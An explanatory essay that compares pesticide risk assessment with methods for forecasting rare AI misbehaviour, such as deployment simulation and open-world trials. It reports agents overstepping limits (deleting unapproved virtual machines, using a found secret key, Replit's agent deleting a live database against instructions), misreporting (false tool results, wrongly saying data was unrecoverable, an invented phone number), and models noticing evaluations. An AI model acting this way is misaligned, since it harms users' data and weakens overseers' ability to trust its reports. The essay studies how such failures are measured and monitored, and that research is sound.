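Toxicologists need to extrapolate because they can test so few species. In *Problems associated with selecting the most sensitive species for toxicity testing*, Cairns and Niederlehner describe a survey that found almost 1,000 species in part of one river system in Georgia, USA. American laboratories commonly tested only about 20 aquatic species, and probably no more than 50 with any regularity. Even among well-tested species, sensitivity to the same chemical often varies 100-fold or 1,000-fold.

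No single species is the most sensitive to every chemical. In long exposures, fathead minnows are about 100 times as sensitive to nitroglycerine as *Daphnia* are, but *Daphnia* are at least 1,000 times as sensitive as the minnows to the insecticide diflubenzuron.

A species sensitivity distribution (SSD) treats the tested species as a sample of all the species in the field. In the log-normal version, assessors assume that the logarithms of the species' sensitivities follow a bell curve. They then calculate the HC5, the concentration that should affect 5% of species:

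HC5 = 10^(*m* − 1.645 · *s*)

Here *m* is the mean of the base-10 logarithms of the test results and *s* is their standard deviation. The 1.645 is there because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose the no observed effect concentrations for eight species are 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 20, 40 and 80 micrograms per litre. The mean of their logarithms is 0.952 and the standard deviation is 0.644:

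HC5 = 10^(0.952 − 1.645 × 0.644) = 0.78 micrograms per litre

Unlike a fixed factor, this method gives a stricter limit when species differ more. If the eight results had the same average but half the spread on the logarithmic scale, the HC5 would be 2.6. However, eight species are too few to locate the curve precisely. In the example, the lower 95% confidence limit for the HC5 is about 0.08, which is a tenth of the estimate and close to the 0.1 obtained by dividing the lowest result by a fixed factor of 10.

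### Objections to the species curve

In *Species Sensitivity Distributions Revisited*, Forbes and Calow (2002) object that the tested species are not a random sample of any real community. Assessors usually take whatever results they can find in the literature, and sometimes combine freshwater and marine species. In 11 published data sets, fish made up 38% of the tested groups on average, and algae and other plants 28%. Forbes and Calow estimate that fish make up about 10% of the species in a typical aquatic community, and plants about 64%.

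To measure the effect, they resampled two of the data sets to match more realistic proportions. The HC5 for cadmium became 3.4 times lower, and the HC5 for LAS, a detergent ingredient, became 3.2 times higher. An assessor could not have known the direction of the error in advance. Cairns and Niederlehner similarly note that choosing species that are easy to keep may favour hardy ones, although a long search for sensitive test species may have had the opposite effect.

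Another objection is that the curve, like the single-species tests behind it, ignores interactions between species. Forbes and Calow accept that these interactions matter less when the chemical harms only a few species.

The curve also weights every species equally. A limit that protected 95% of India's bird species could still have been disastrous if the *Gyps* vultures were among the other 5%.

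The choice of curve also matters, because the commonly used curves differ most in the tails, where assessors read off the HC5, and none consistently fits best. Assessors could instead rank the results and read off the 5% point without fitting a curve, but they would need at least 19 species, because the most sensitive of *n* species marks the 1/(*n* + 1) point.

Forbes and Calow conclude, however, that curves based on published data may often overestimate risk. They cite a comparison in which the curves predicted harm to 10–52% of the tested groups at concentrations that had no observed effect on experimental communities in mesocosms. Their main complaint is that an exact-looking percentage can hide how haphazardly assessors chose the species.

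### Forecasting rare answers from language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for queries to a language model. A model's output is partly random, so the same query might produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The paper calls the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Even if a test produces no harmful answers, these probabilities can show which queries were most likely to produce one.

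Their main method, the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer query, such as the worst in 100,000, and convert its score back to a probability.

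The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the highest values in large samples. The distribution's upper tail is almost straight when plotted this way.

In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows, and the line supplies the other two.

| One query in | Score of at least | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.00014% |
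| 1,000 | −2.1 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.1 | 5% |

The worst query in the test would produce the harmful answer about three times in 10,000 attempts, so a tester who tried each query once would probably not see it. The worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about once in 20 attempts.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers. They used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability in a large set, then compared the forecast with the true value.

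Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some errors were much larger, since the average was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold.

They also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, using the mean and standard deviation, much as toxicologists do for the HC5. This log-normal baseline underestimated the worst query in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The baseline probably did worse because most queries are very unlikely to produce the harmful answer, so their scores are little help in estimating the risk from the few that might.

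A second set of experiments covered what the paper calls misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the baseline forecasts by 12. However, the "actions" were single answers to multiple-choice questions. No agent ran a command or changed a file, so the experiments did not measure agents' side effects.

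### Later work on rare failures

When a model rarely gives a harmful answer to a prompt, measuring the probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed by using importance sampling. They altered a model internally so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

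Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. The model Phi-4 had an estimated 5-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one question, and a 1.5-in-1,000 chance when the question was reworded. A test with only one wording of each question could therefore miss the worst case. By measuring the risk of 30% of their reworded queries, they could forecast the worst risk among the rest fairly well. They tested only single queries, and only on models that don't reason before answering.

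Other researchers have tried to estimate the probability of even rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an agent that deletes a company's live database, but their experiments measured how often two small language models produced particular kinds of text, some with a probability of only one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also studied small models and found that the best method depended on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate failure rates on benchmarks that models almost always pass.

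In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often artificially generated prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method needs no access to a model's internals, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They caution that their figures are useful for comparing models but are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

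In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined when the Gumbel-tail forecast goes wrong. They used it to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word on toxic prompts written by real users. The forecast was too low for all 11 models.

Another experiment applied the forecast to a simple simulated agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none with traps, while 1,920 layouts in use would include about three with traps. If the test includes no traps, its results show only how the agent behaves without them, and fitting a better curve to those results would not help.

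Their remedy is to train the model or agent so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In the grid experiment, this reduced the average squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training on the task reduced it 15-fold. With a language model that had to keep a password secret, the new method reduced the error about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for ordinary safety training. Both experiments included the rare cases in training, so developers could not use the method in the same way for a danger they hadn't thought of. The grid experiment comes closest to testing an agent, but its risk score measured how far the agent fell short of the best possible result, not side effects.

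### Extending the tail to cases nobody sampled

The species curve and the Gumbel-tail forecast both assume that untested cases follow the same pattern as tested ones, but the species curve extends less far beyond the data. With eight species tested, the most sensitive one is placed one-ninth (11%) of the way up the distribution, so the curve only has to extend from 11% to 5%. To forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, Jones and colleagues had to extend their line to queries 100 times as rare.

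The researchers also had two advantages over toxicologists. They drew their small and large sets of queries from the same source, and they could check each forecast against the larger set. Toxicologists can rarely test the species in a river that their sample left out.

Both methods fail when the field contains a kind of case that the test never sampled. In the eight-species example, the fitted curve implies that only about two species in a million are sensitive to 0.01 micrograms per litre, so an assessor would not expect to find one in a river with 1,000 species. Such an inference can be badly wrong. A curve fitted to Chinook, zebrafish and other fish that tolerate 6PPD-quinone could easily have missed the sensitivity of coho salmon. The rare layouts with traps caused the same problem for the Gumbel-tail forecast.

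To forecast an agent's side effects this way, an evaluator would first need a risk score for each task. One option is to run each task many times and record how often the agent makes an unauthorised change. Running SABench's 201 tasks 100 times each would take 20,100 runs for a single model, about nine times as many as the study used for all 11 models. Even then, a task with no unauthorised changes in 100 runs could have a true rate of up to 3%. The evaluator could save some runs by dropping tasks that looked safe early, since the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores.

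The choice of tasks would be a bigger problem than the cost. Every SABench task contains a trap, so a line fitted to its scores would forecast only the worst result among many similar traps. To forecast the worst result among a million real requests, the evaluator would need a sample of real requests.

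## Trials between the laboratory and open use

Ecologists and AI developers have both devised trials that include some real-world conditions, such as a real community of species or a sample of real requests, without releasing the chemical or the agent everywhere. Ecologists use mesocosms, often experimental ponds. AI developers can take the openings of real conversations and have a new model continue them, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Researchers also give agents a few long tasks on live services, in what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations.

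### How a pond experiment works

A pond study of a pesticide can take a year or more. Researchers fill a set of similar ponds or ditches with sediment, plants and water that contains plankton. Flying insects arrive by themselves, and the researchers may add snails or freshwater shrimps. After some months, when the communities have settled, the researchers sample every pond to check how similar they are. They then choose at random which ponds to leave untreated and apply the pesticide to the others at a range of concentrations. For months afterwards they measure how much pesticide remains and count the animals, until the treated ponds resemble the untreated ones again or the study ends.

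Van den Brink, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (1996) describe such a study in *Effects of the insecticide Dursban 4E (active ingredient chlorpyrifos) in outdoor experimental ditches*. They left four of 12 ditches untreated and gave the other eight a single dose of chlorpyrifos at 0.1, 0.9, 6 or 44 micrograms per litre, with two ditches at each concentration. Samples taken from four weeks before the dose to 24 weeks after it contained 178 kinds of invertebrate. Insects and crustaceans declined at 0.9 micrograms per litre and above, but the team found no effect at 0.1. They judged that the invertebrate community had recovered at every concentration within 24 weeks.

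In the EU, pond studies belong to the higher tiers of the assessment. Under EFSA's 2013 guidance on aquatic organisms, assessors generally divide the results of these studies by only 2–4, instead of the 100 used for short-term laboratory tests. Dividing a no-effect concentration of 0.1 micrograms per litre by 2 would give a regulatory acceptable concentration (RAC) of 0.05 micrograms per litre. The guidance also allows assessors to accept some effects that disappear within about eight weeks, so a recovery that took 24 weeks would be too slow.

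### What a pond study can miss

Each pond takes up land, and specialists have to identify thousands of small animals from it, so few studies have many ponds. This makes moderate harm hard to detect, because untreated ponds also differ from each other. The smallest fall in numbers that would be statistically significant is roughly

smallest detectable fall = 1 − exp(−*t* · *s* · √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

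Here *a* is the number of control ponds, *b* is the number of treated ponds and *s* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the counts. Suppose *s* is 0.5, so mayfly counts in similar ponds typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6. With four control ponds and two treated ponds, the statistical multiplier *t* is 2.13 and the smallest detectable fall is 60%. With eight ponds in each group, the smallest detectable fall would still be 36%.

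A study with few ponds can therefore overestimate the concentration that has no effect. It can also make recovery look faster than it is, because ecologists usually consider a population recovered when they can no longer find a significant difference from the controls.

The choice of species causes other errors. Researchers often leave out fish, which would eat the invertebrates they want to count. A study of a few months is also too short to show much about insects that take two years to mature. Animals that can't fly may not be able to return to an isolated pond, which makes recovery look slower than it would be in a connected stream. Flying insects may return unusually fast from untreated ponds next door, whereas a farmer may spray every field along a real stream.

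### How deployment simulation works

Ponds contain a real community but little replication. Deployment simulation offers a great deal of replication, because a developer can regenerate hundreds of thousands of responses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method that they developed at OpenAI:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
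2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade each response for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The method simulates only one response per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

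The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful responses, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. None of the 20 covers unwanted changes to files or accounts.

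The researchers filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They replaced them in April, after making the simulation more realistic but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For nine kinds of harmful content, the team also made forecasts with OpenAI's conventional safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, deployment simulation had predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

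Three of the six errors with the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the models produced extremist content in response to those prompts, so the test gave no direction of change. Without those three cases, deployment simulation still did better, with 9 of 10 correct compared with 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts, but this is a small number of cases.

Forecasting the actual rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. An evaluator could also make a forecast without a simulation, by assuming that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall on the team's main statistical measure.

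The method did better than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. That assumption was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Evaluators can't use the method only for rates that will change, because they don't know beforehand which ones will. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 responses.

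| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content that breaks the rules | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

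The simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in misstated tool results, which a forecast of no change would have missed. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

These results give the paired rates an evaluator needs to calculate an extrapolation factor. Across all 20 categories, the real rate was typically about 1.5 times the forecast. The formula given earlier yields a factor of about 6, which should cover a new category with 95% probability but would not have covered calculator hacking. Because all 20 pairs come from one release and share any faults in its simulation, they are weaker evidence about the next release than pairs from 20 releases would be.

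The researchers also checked whether the method could find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind they knew of in ChatGPT during the study. When they simulated that release afterwards, their automatic search found calculator hacking. This is limited evidence that the search would find other kinds, because it tested only one, fairly common behaviour.

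### Why the simulated environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can fail because users make different requests after the release, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations in the simulation. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated environment. To measure the effect of the change in requests, they compared these answers with GPT-5.4's simulated answers to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

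With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The bigger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software than ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on a working browser tool.

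Sandbox designers could use the same check. If an agent already in use makes more unauthorised changes on real tasks than on sandbox copies of those tasks, the sandbox is missing something. The designers could look for the fault before relying on the sandbox to test the agent's successor.

### Whether models notice the simulation

Because the conversations begin with real users, they contain few signs of a test. The team measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

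| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classes the conversation as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Model reasons about how others grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The model usually recognised conventional tests by their format, such as an exam question. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The rates were similar in real use and simulation, which suggests that evaluation awareness did little to distort these forecasts, at least for ordinary chat.

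### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of tool calls, and the result of each can depend on files, websites and earlier actions. Williams and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to reconstruct all the systems involved exactly, but that an unreleased agent with access to the live systems could leak data or make damaging changes during the test, causing the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

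Their solution was to have a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. If the new agent ran a command, the second model wrote a plausible result. The researchers gave that model four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands safely
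- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulation in 11.6% of cases without the extra help and in 49.5% with all of it, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past runs and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use. Comparing these rates is more relevant to side effects, because a continuation can look convincing and still omit the circumstance that would have led the agent to overstep.

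### Forecasts for later agents

OpenAI has since used the method before releasing newer models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes simulated coding work by the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use showed a similar rise. This is encouraging but not a clean test, because some of the simulated tasks came from employees already using an early version of the model.

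In one incident during real use, an agent caused a clear side effect. An employee had allowed it to delete three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

OpenAI has not checked its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the real rates, because it changed the simulation too much after making them for the comparison to be fair. If developers keep improving their tests between releases, they may never collect enough comparable pairs of forecast and real rates to estimate a reliable extrapolation factor.

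OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the company's next major model on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's simulated runs received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages without asking for permission.

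OpenAI also tested both models in invented office applications, where testers had deliberately created opportunities for mistakes. With the default user instructions, Astra again did better, causing unintended outcomes in 3.0% of cases compared with 8.0% for Sol. These rates are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary work.

Evaluation awareness was more of a problem in these simulations than in ordinary chat. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. OpenAI says the two figures are not directly comparable because several models produced the original runs. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement is therefore less likely to have come from Astra behaving well only when it noticed the simulation, although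 a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Even a simulation this large can miss rare harm. The automatic monitor flagged no action by either model as part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/*n* rule, 54,218 runs without such a flag are compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000, even if the monitor misses nothing. For chat, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

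Outsiders face a further difficulty because developers keep their users' conversations private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were useful for ordinary conversation, but the errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents were about 37 times as large as for the others. An independent evaluator forecasting an agent's side effects would therefore need newer records that include tool use.

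### Trials on live services

Open-world evaluations avoid the problem of imitating tools by letting the agent use real ones. Kapoor and colleagues describe these trials along five dimensions:

- **Openness:** whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** whether the task would take a person days or weeks.
- **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough to examine each one closely.
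- **Human intervention:** whether people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** whether the verdict rests mainly on a close reading of the agent's records.

A trial needn't meet all five conditions. A long task in a sandbox can count, for example, if people examine the run in depth.

In one trial, researchers asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent combined Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. It had its own virtual machine and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service. In about 45 minutes it built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app, which Apple approved ten days later.

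People had to intervene five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, when it couldn't find login details it had already received. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

Apple's form also asked for a phone number. The agent invented one from a range reserved for fictional use instead of asking the researchers. A test that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a success. The researchers had been checking on the agent every day, but they discovered the false number only when they read the records later.

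The side effect was small, but it involved a real company that relied on the form. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged it, because they had told the agent that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed. They had also told the agent that it was being evaluated. This makes the trial weaker evidence of how the agent would behave unobserved, though it hardly weakens the evidence that an agent can publish an app.

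The team took precautions to protect outsiders. In two rehearsals they stopped before submitting anything, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. During the trial itself, a person had to approve the app's public release. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because people could use similar agents to flood the store with apps.

Other trials have gone worse. AI Village is a long-running project that gives several agents computers and goals such as raising money for charity. Its agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend having a second agent watch the first and raise an alarm during the run.

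### What a handful of runs can show

A single run can prove that a side effect is possible but can hardly measure how often it happens. If an agent invents a phone number in its only run, the true rate could reasonably be anything from 5% to 100%. If it doesn't invent one, the rate could still be as high as 95%.

Researchers could repeat the trial, but the results may not be comparable. Websites change, reviewers make different decisions, and a later agent might find a published account of the earlier trial. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did by itself. Researchers also can't be sure of finding every mistake in the records, which may run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

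CRUX, the project behind the app trial, plans to run new experiments every one to two months, according to Princeton University. These would provide case histories, but because the task would differ each time, they wouldn't establish how often any one kind of side effect occurs.

### Choosing between the trials

| | Mesocosm | Deployment simulation | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real weather and many species, but usually one pesticide and few long-lived animals | Real requests, but simulated tools and no reaction from users | Live services and real people |
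| Control | Untreated ponds and chosen doses | Old and new models can answer the same requests | Little, because services change and people may step in |
| Sample size | Often about a dozen ponds | Tens or hundreds of thousands of responses | One or a few runs |
| Risk to outsiders | Low if the pond is well enclosed | Low if the tools can't change live systems, though developers must protect users' privacy | Real, although permissions and human approval can limit it |

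A mesocosm can reveal how a pesticide affects one species through another, and how quickly short-lived animals recover. Deployment simulation has no close equivalent, because it ends after a single response, before any user or colleague reacts. It could show that an agent tends to delete the wrong virtual machine, but not that the owner then loses a week restoring it. It works best for counting fairly common oversteps, such as using a password without permission.

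Open-world evaluations are better for discovering side effects that nobody has written a test for. Evaluators could then measure those effects by simulation. After the app trial, for example, they could write a grader that detects invented personal details and run it on thousands of simulated form-filling tasks. They would need to include enough of these tasks, since a sample of coding work might contain almost none.

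Even together, these trials would probably miss harm that builds up over years or arises only after many people have changed how they work because of a new agent.

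## Monitoring after release

Post-release monitoring is the systematic observation of a chemical's or an AI agent's effects once it is in use. It can identify harm that no trial has revealed, whereas an extrapolation factor can at best leave a margin for that harm.

Suppose a company learns that its office agent has deleted the wrong file 40 times. To judge whether that is a lot, the company needs to know how many tasks the agent has done, and how often the previous version or a human employee makes the same mistake. It also has to keep checking for long enough, since nobody may miss a deleted tax record until the end of the year. It needs a way to tell whether the agent, the user or another program deleted each file. Someone must also have the authority to restrict the agent if it makes too many mistakes.

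Pesticide programmes have had trouble with every one of these requirements.

### Looking for the right pesticides at the right time

EU countries already have to monitor their rivers under the Water Framework Directive of 2000. They test for listed substances and compare the results with official quality standards. In *Three reasons why the Water Framework Directive fails to identify pesticide risks*, Weisner, Arle and colleagues (2022) checked how much this approach overlooks, using 91 agricultural streams from the German survey that Liess and colleagues had analysed.

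The team assessed the same streams in two ways. They first imitated the standard scheme, using water samples taken every three weeks and counting only listed pesticides that exceeded the official standards. This identified 11 pesticides at 35% of sites. They then added samples that automatic devices collected when rain raised the water level, tested for 75 pesticides and 33 breakdown products, and compared the results with regulatory acceptable concentrations (RACs). This identified 39 substances at 81% of sites.

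*The “Kleingewässer-Monitoring” (KgM)* (Weisner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, has further figures that help separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows how many substances exceeded their limits.

| Water samples | Official list and standards | Wider list and RACs |
|---|---|---|
| Every three weeks | 11 | 32 |
| Every three weeks and after rain | 16 | 39 |

The wider list and different limits made more difference than the timing. About three quarters of the pesticides on the official lists were no longer approved in Germany, and the lists covered only 18 of the 301 that were approved. Thiacloprid, an insecticide that caused a quarter of RAC exceedances, was not on the lists. The EU made it a candidate in 2015 but banned its use on crops in 2020 before adding it.

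Pesticide peaks in the samples taken after rain were on average 8.3 times as high as those in the regular samples. Only 7% of regular sampling visits fell on days with enough rain to wash pesticides off the fields.

The 81%, like the other figures for sites, includes any stream with even one measurement above a limit. But the team couldn't measure pyrethroids, insecticides that harm aquatic life at very low concentrations, so more than 39 substances may have been above their limits.

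### Finding the cause

A high concentration of a pesticide in surface water doesn't show who put it there. In *Linking chemical surface water monitoring and pesticide regulation in selected European countries* (2024), Spycher, Kalf and colleagues compared seven countries' monitoring programmes and found that only Sweden had records of pesticide use in its monitored catchments. In Germany, researchers obtained farmers' records for land upstream of the survey sites only after several court decisions. They could then trace some of the pesticides to individual sprayings.

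Linking a pesticide to harm is hard because intensively farmed areas differ from others in many ways. Schäfer and colleagues suggest placing standard bumblebee colonies in areas with different levels of pesticide use. Because the colonies start out alike, later differences between them are easier to attribute to their surroundings. Replicated field experiments could then help separate the pesticide's effects from those of other features of the surroundings.

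### The French programme

In 2017 Alice Milner and Ian Boyd, then chief scientific adviser to the UK's environment ministry, proposed a permanent system for tracking the harm pesticides do in use. Their article in *Science*, *Toward pesticidovigilance*, modeled the system on the monitoring of medicines. They argued that regulators wrongly assume a pesticide that passes small-scale tests will also be safe when farmers spray it across whole landscapes. They also pointed out that regulators don't limit the total amount used in an area.

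France had started a programme of this kind two years earlier. *Ten years of phytopharmacovigilance in France* (2025), by ANSES, the French agency that authorises pesticides, describes it as the only one in Europe. ANSES collects data from about 20 partners, including poison centres, water and air monitoring services, and a network that investigates deaths of wild animals. It also follows the scientific literature and accepts reports from the public. A tax on pesticide sales pays for extra studies.

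Because ANSES also issues the authorisations, it can act on what it finds. In autumn 2018, residents and walkers in western France fell ill after farmers treated lamb's lettuce fields with metam-sodium. Unusually hot, dry weather had made the chemical's breakdown product evaporate from the soil. ANSES then searched the poison centres' records, which nobody had previously searched for such cases, and found that smaller poisonings had been occurring regularly for years. It later withdrew the products, a decision it announced in *Products containing metam-sodium*.

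Monitoring can also show that a remedy hasn't worked. The weedkiller prosulfocarb turned up in apples and watercress, which farmers don't treat with it. ANSES responded in 2017 and 2018 by restricting the weedkiller's use within a kilometre of vulnerable crops that were ready for harvest, but in 2023 it was still finding residues above the legal limit.

ANSES reviewed another weedkiller, S-metolachlor, after monitoring showed that its breakdown products were common in drinking water. It first lowered the permitted doses. ANSES's *S-metolachlor* explains that the agency then estimated groundwater concentrations under the new rules, found them still too high, and began to withdraw the main uses based on this new prediction.

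These successes concern people, food and water. ANSES acknowledges major gaps in what it knows about wildlife's exposure to pesticides and their effects on biodiversity. It also lacks records of what farmers spray on each field, so it relies on sales figures and occasional surveys. In ten years it classed 19 reports as alerts, but it can't calculate a rate of harm from them because it doesn't know how much pesticide people used in comparable conditions.

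### Results that nobody has to act on

Most European regulators have done less with their data. None of the six EU countries in Spycher and colleagues' survey had ever asked the European Commission to review a pesticide because of its concentration in rivers or streams. Of the 20 pesticides on the EU's list of priority substances, 13 were already banned for use on crops, but river monitoring had played no part in those decisions. EU law allows regulators to reopen an approval at any time but doesn't specify what level of contamination should prompt a review.

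Opponents can also demand more certainty about the cause than monitoring can provide. When German officials tried to use the stream survey to tighten authorisations, some interested parties objected that researchers had not fully ruled out spills or misuse by farmers. Hardly any survey of real streams could rule these out. Switzerland has a more workable rule that requires the authorities to re-evaluate a pesticide if it exceeds its limits "widely and frequently". Such measurements don't prove that the authorisation was wrong, but they are enough to require a review.

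The Netherlands takes a middle course, in which the government and manufacturers agree on plans to reduce emissions of the worst pesticides. For the insecticide imidacloprid, the share of measurements above the RAC fell from 28.5% in 2015 to 10% in 2021. Spycher and colleagues attribute part of this fall to the plan. However, the EU banned outdoor use of imidacloprid in 2018, so it is unclear how much the plan contributed.

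### Incident reports, logs and rates for agents

An incident report describes one event involving an AI agent in use and can prove that a side effect is possible. A usage log records the agent's commands and messages, which can help show how the event happened. To measure how often a kind of harm occurs, someone has to define it, check all the logs or a random sample for it, and estimate how many cases the check missed.

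Incident reports can still be useful, as they have been in medicine. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports to a US database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Regulators then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Health authorities also know roughly how many doses people have received, whereas people who report accidents with AI agents usually have no comparable figure.

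### Four accidents in real use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate live databases from those used for development.

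A sandbox test could have shown this behaviour. It would have needed only an invented database, an instruction to leave it alone, and a program that compared its contents before and after. Public accounts of the accident don't mention such a test, so the problem may have been that nobody ran one rather than that a test gave misleading results.

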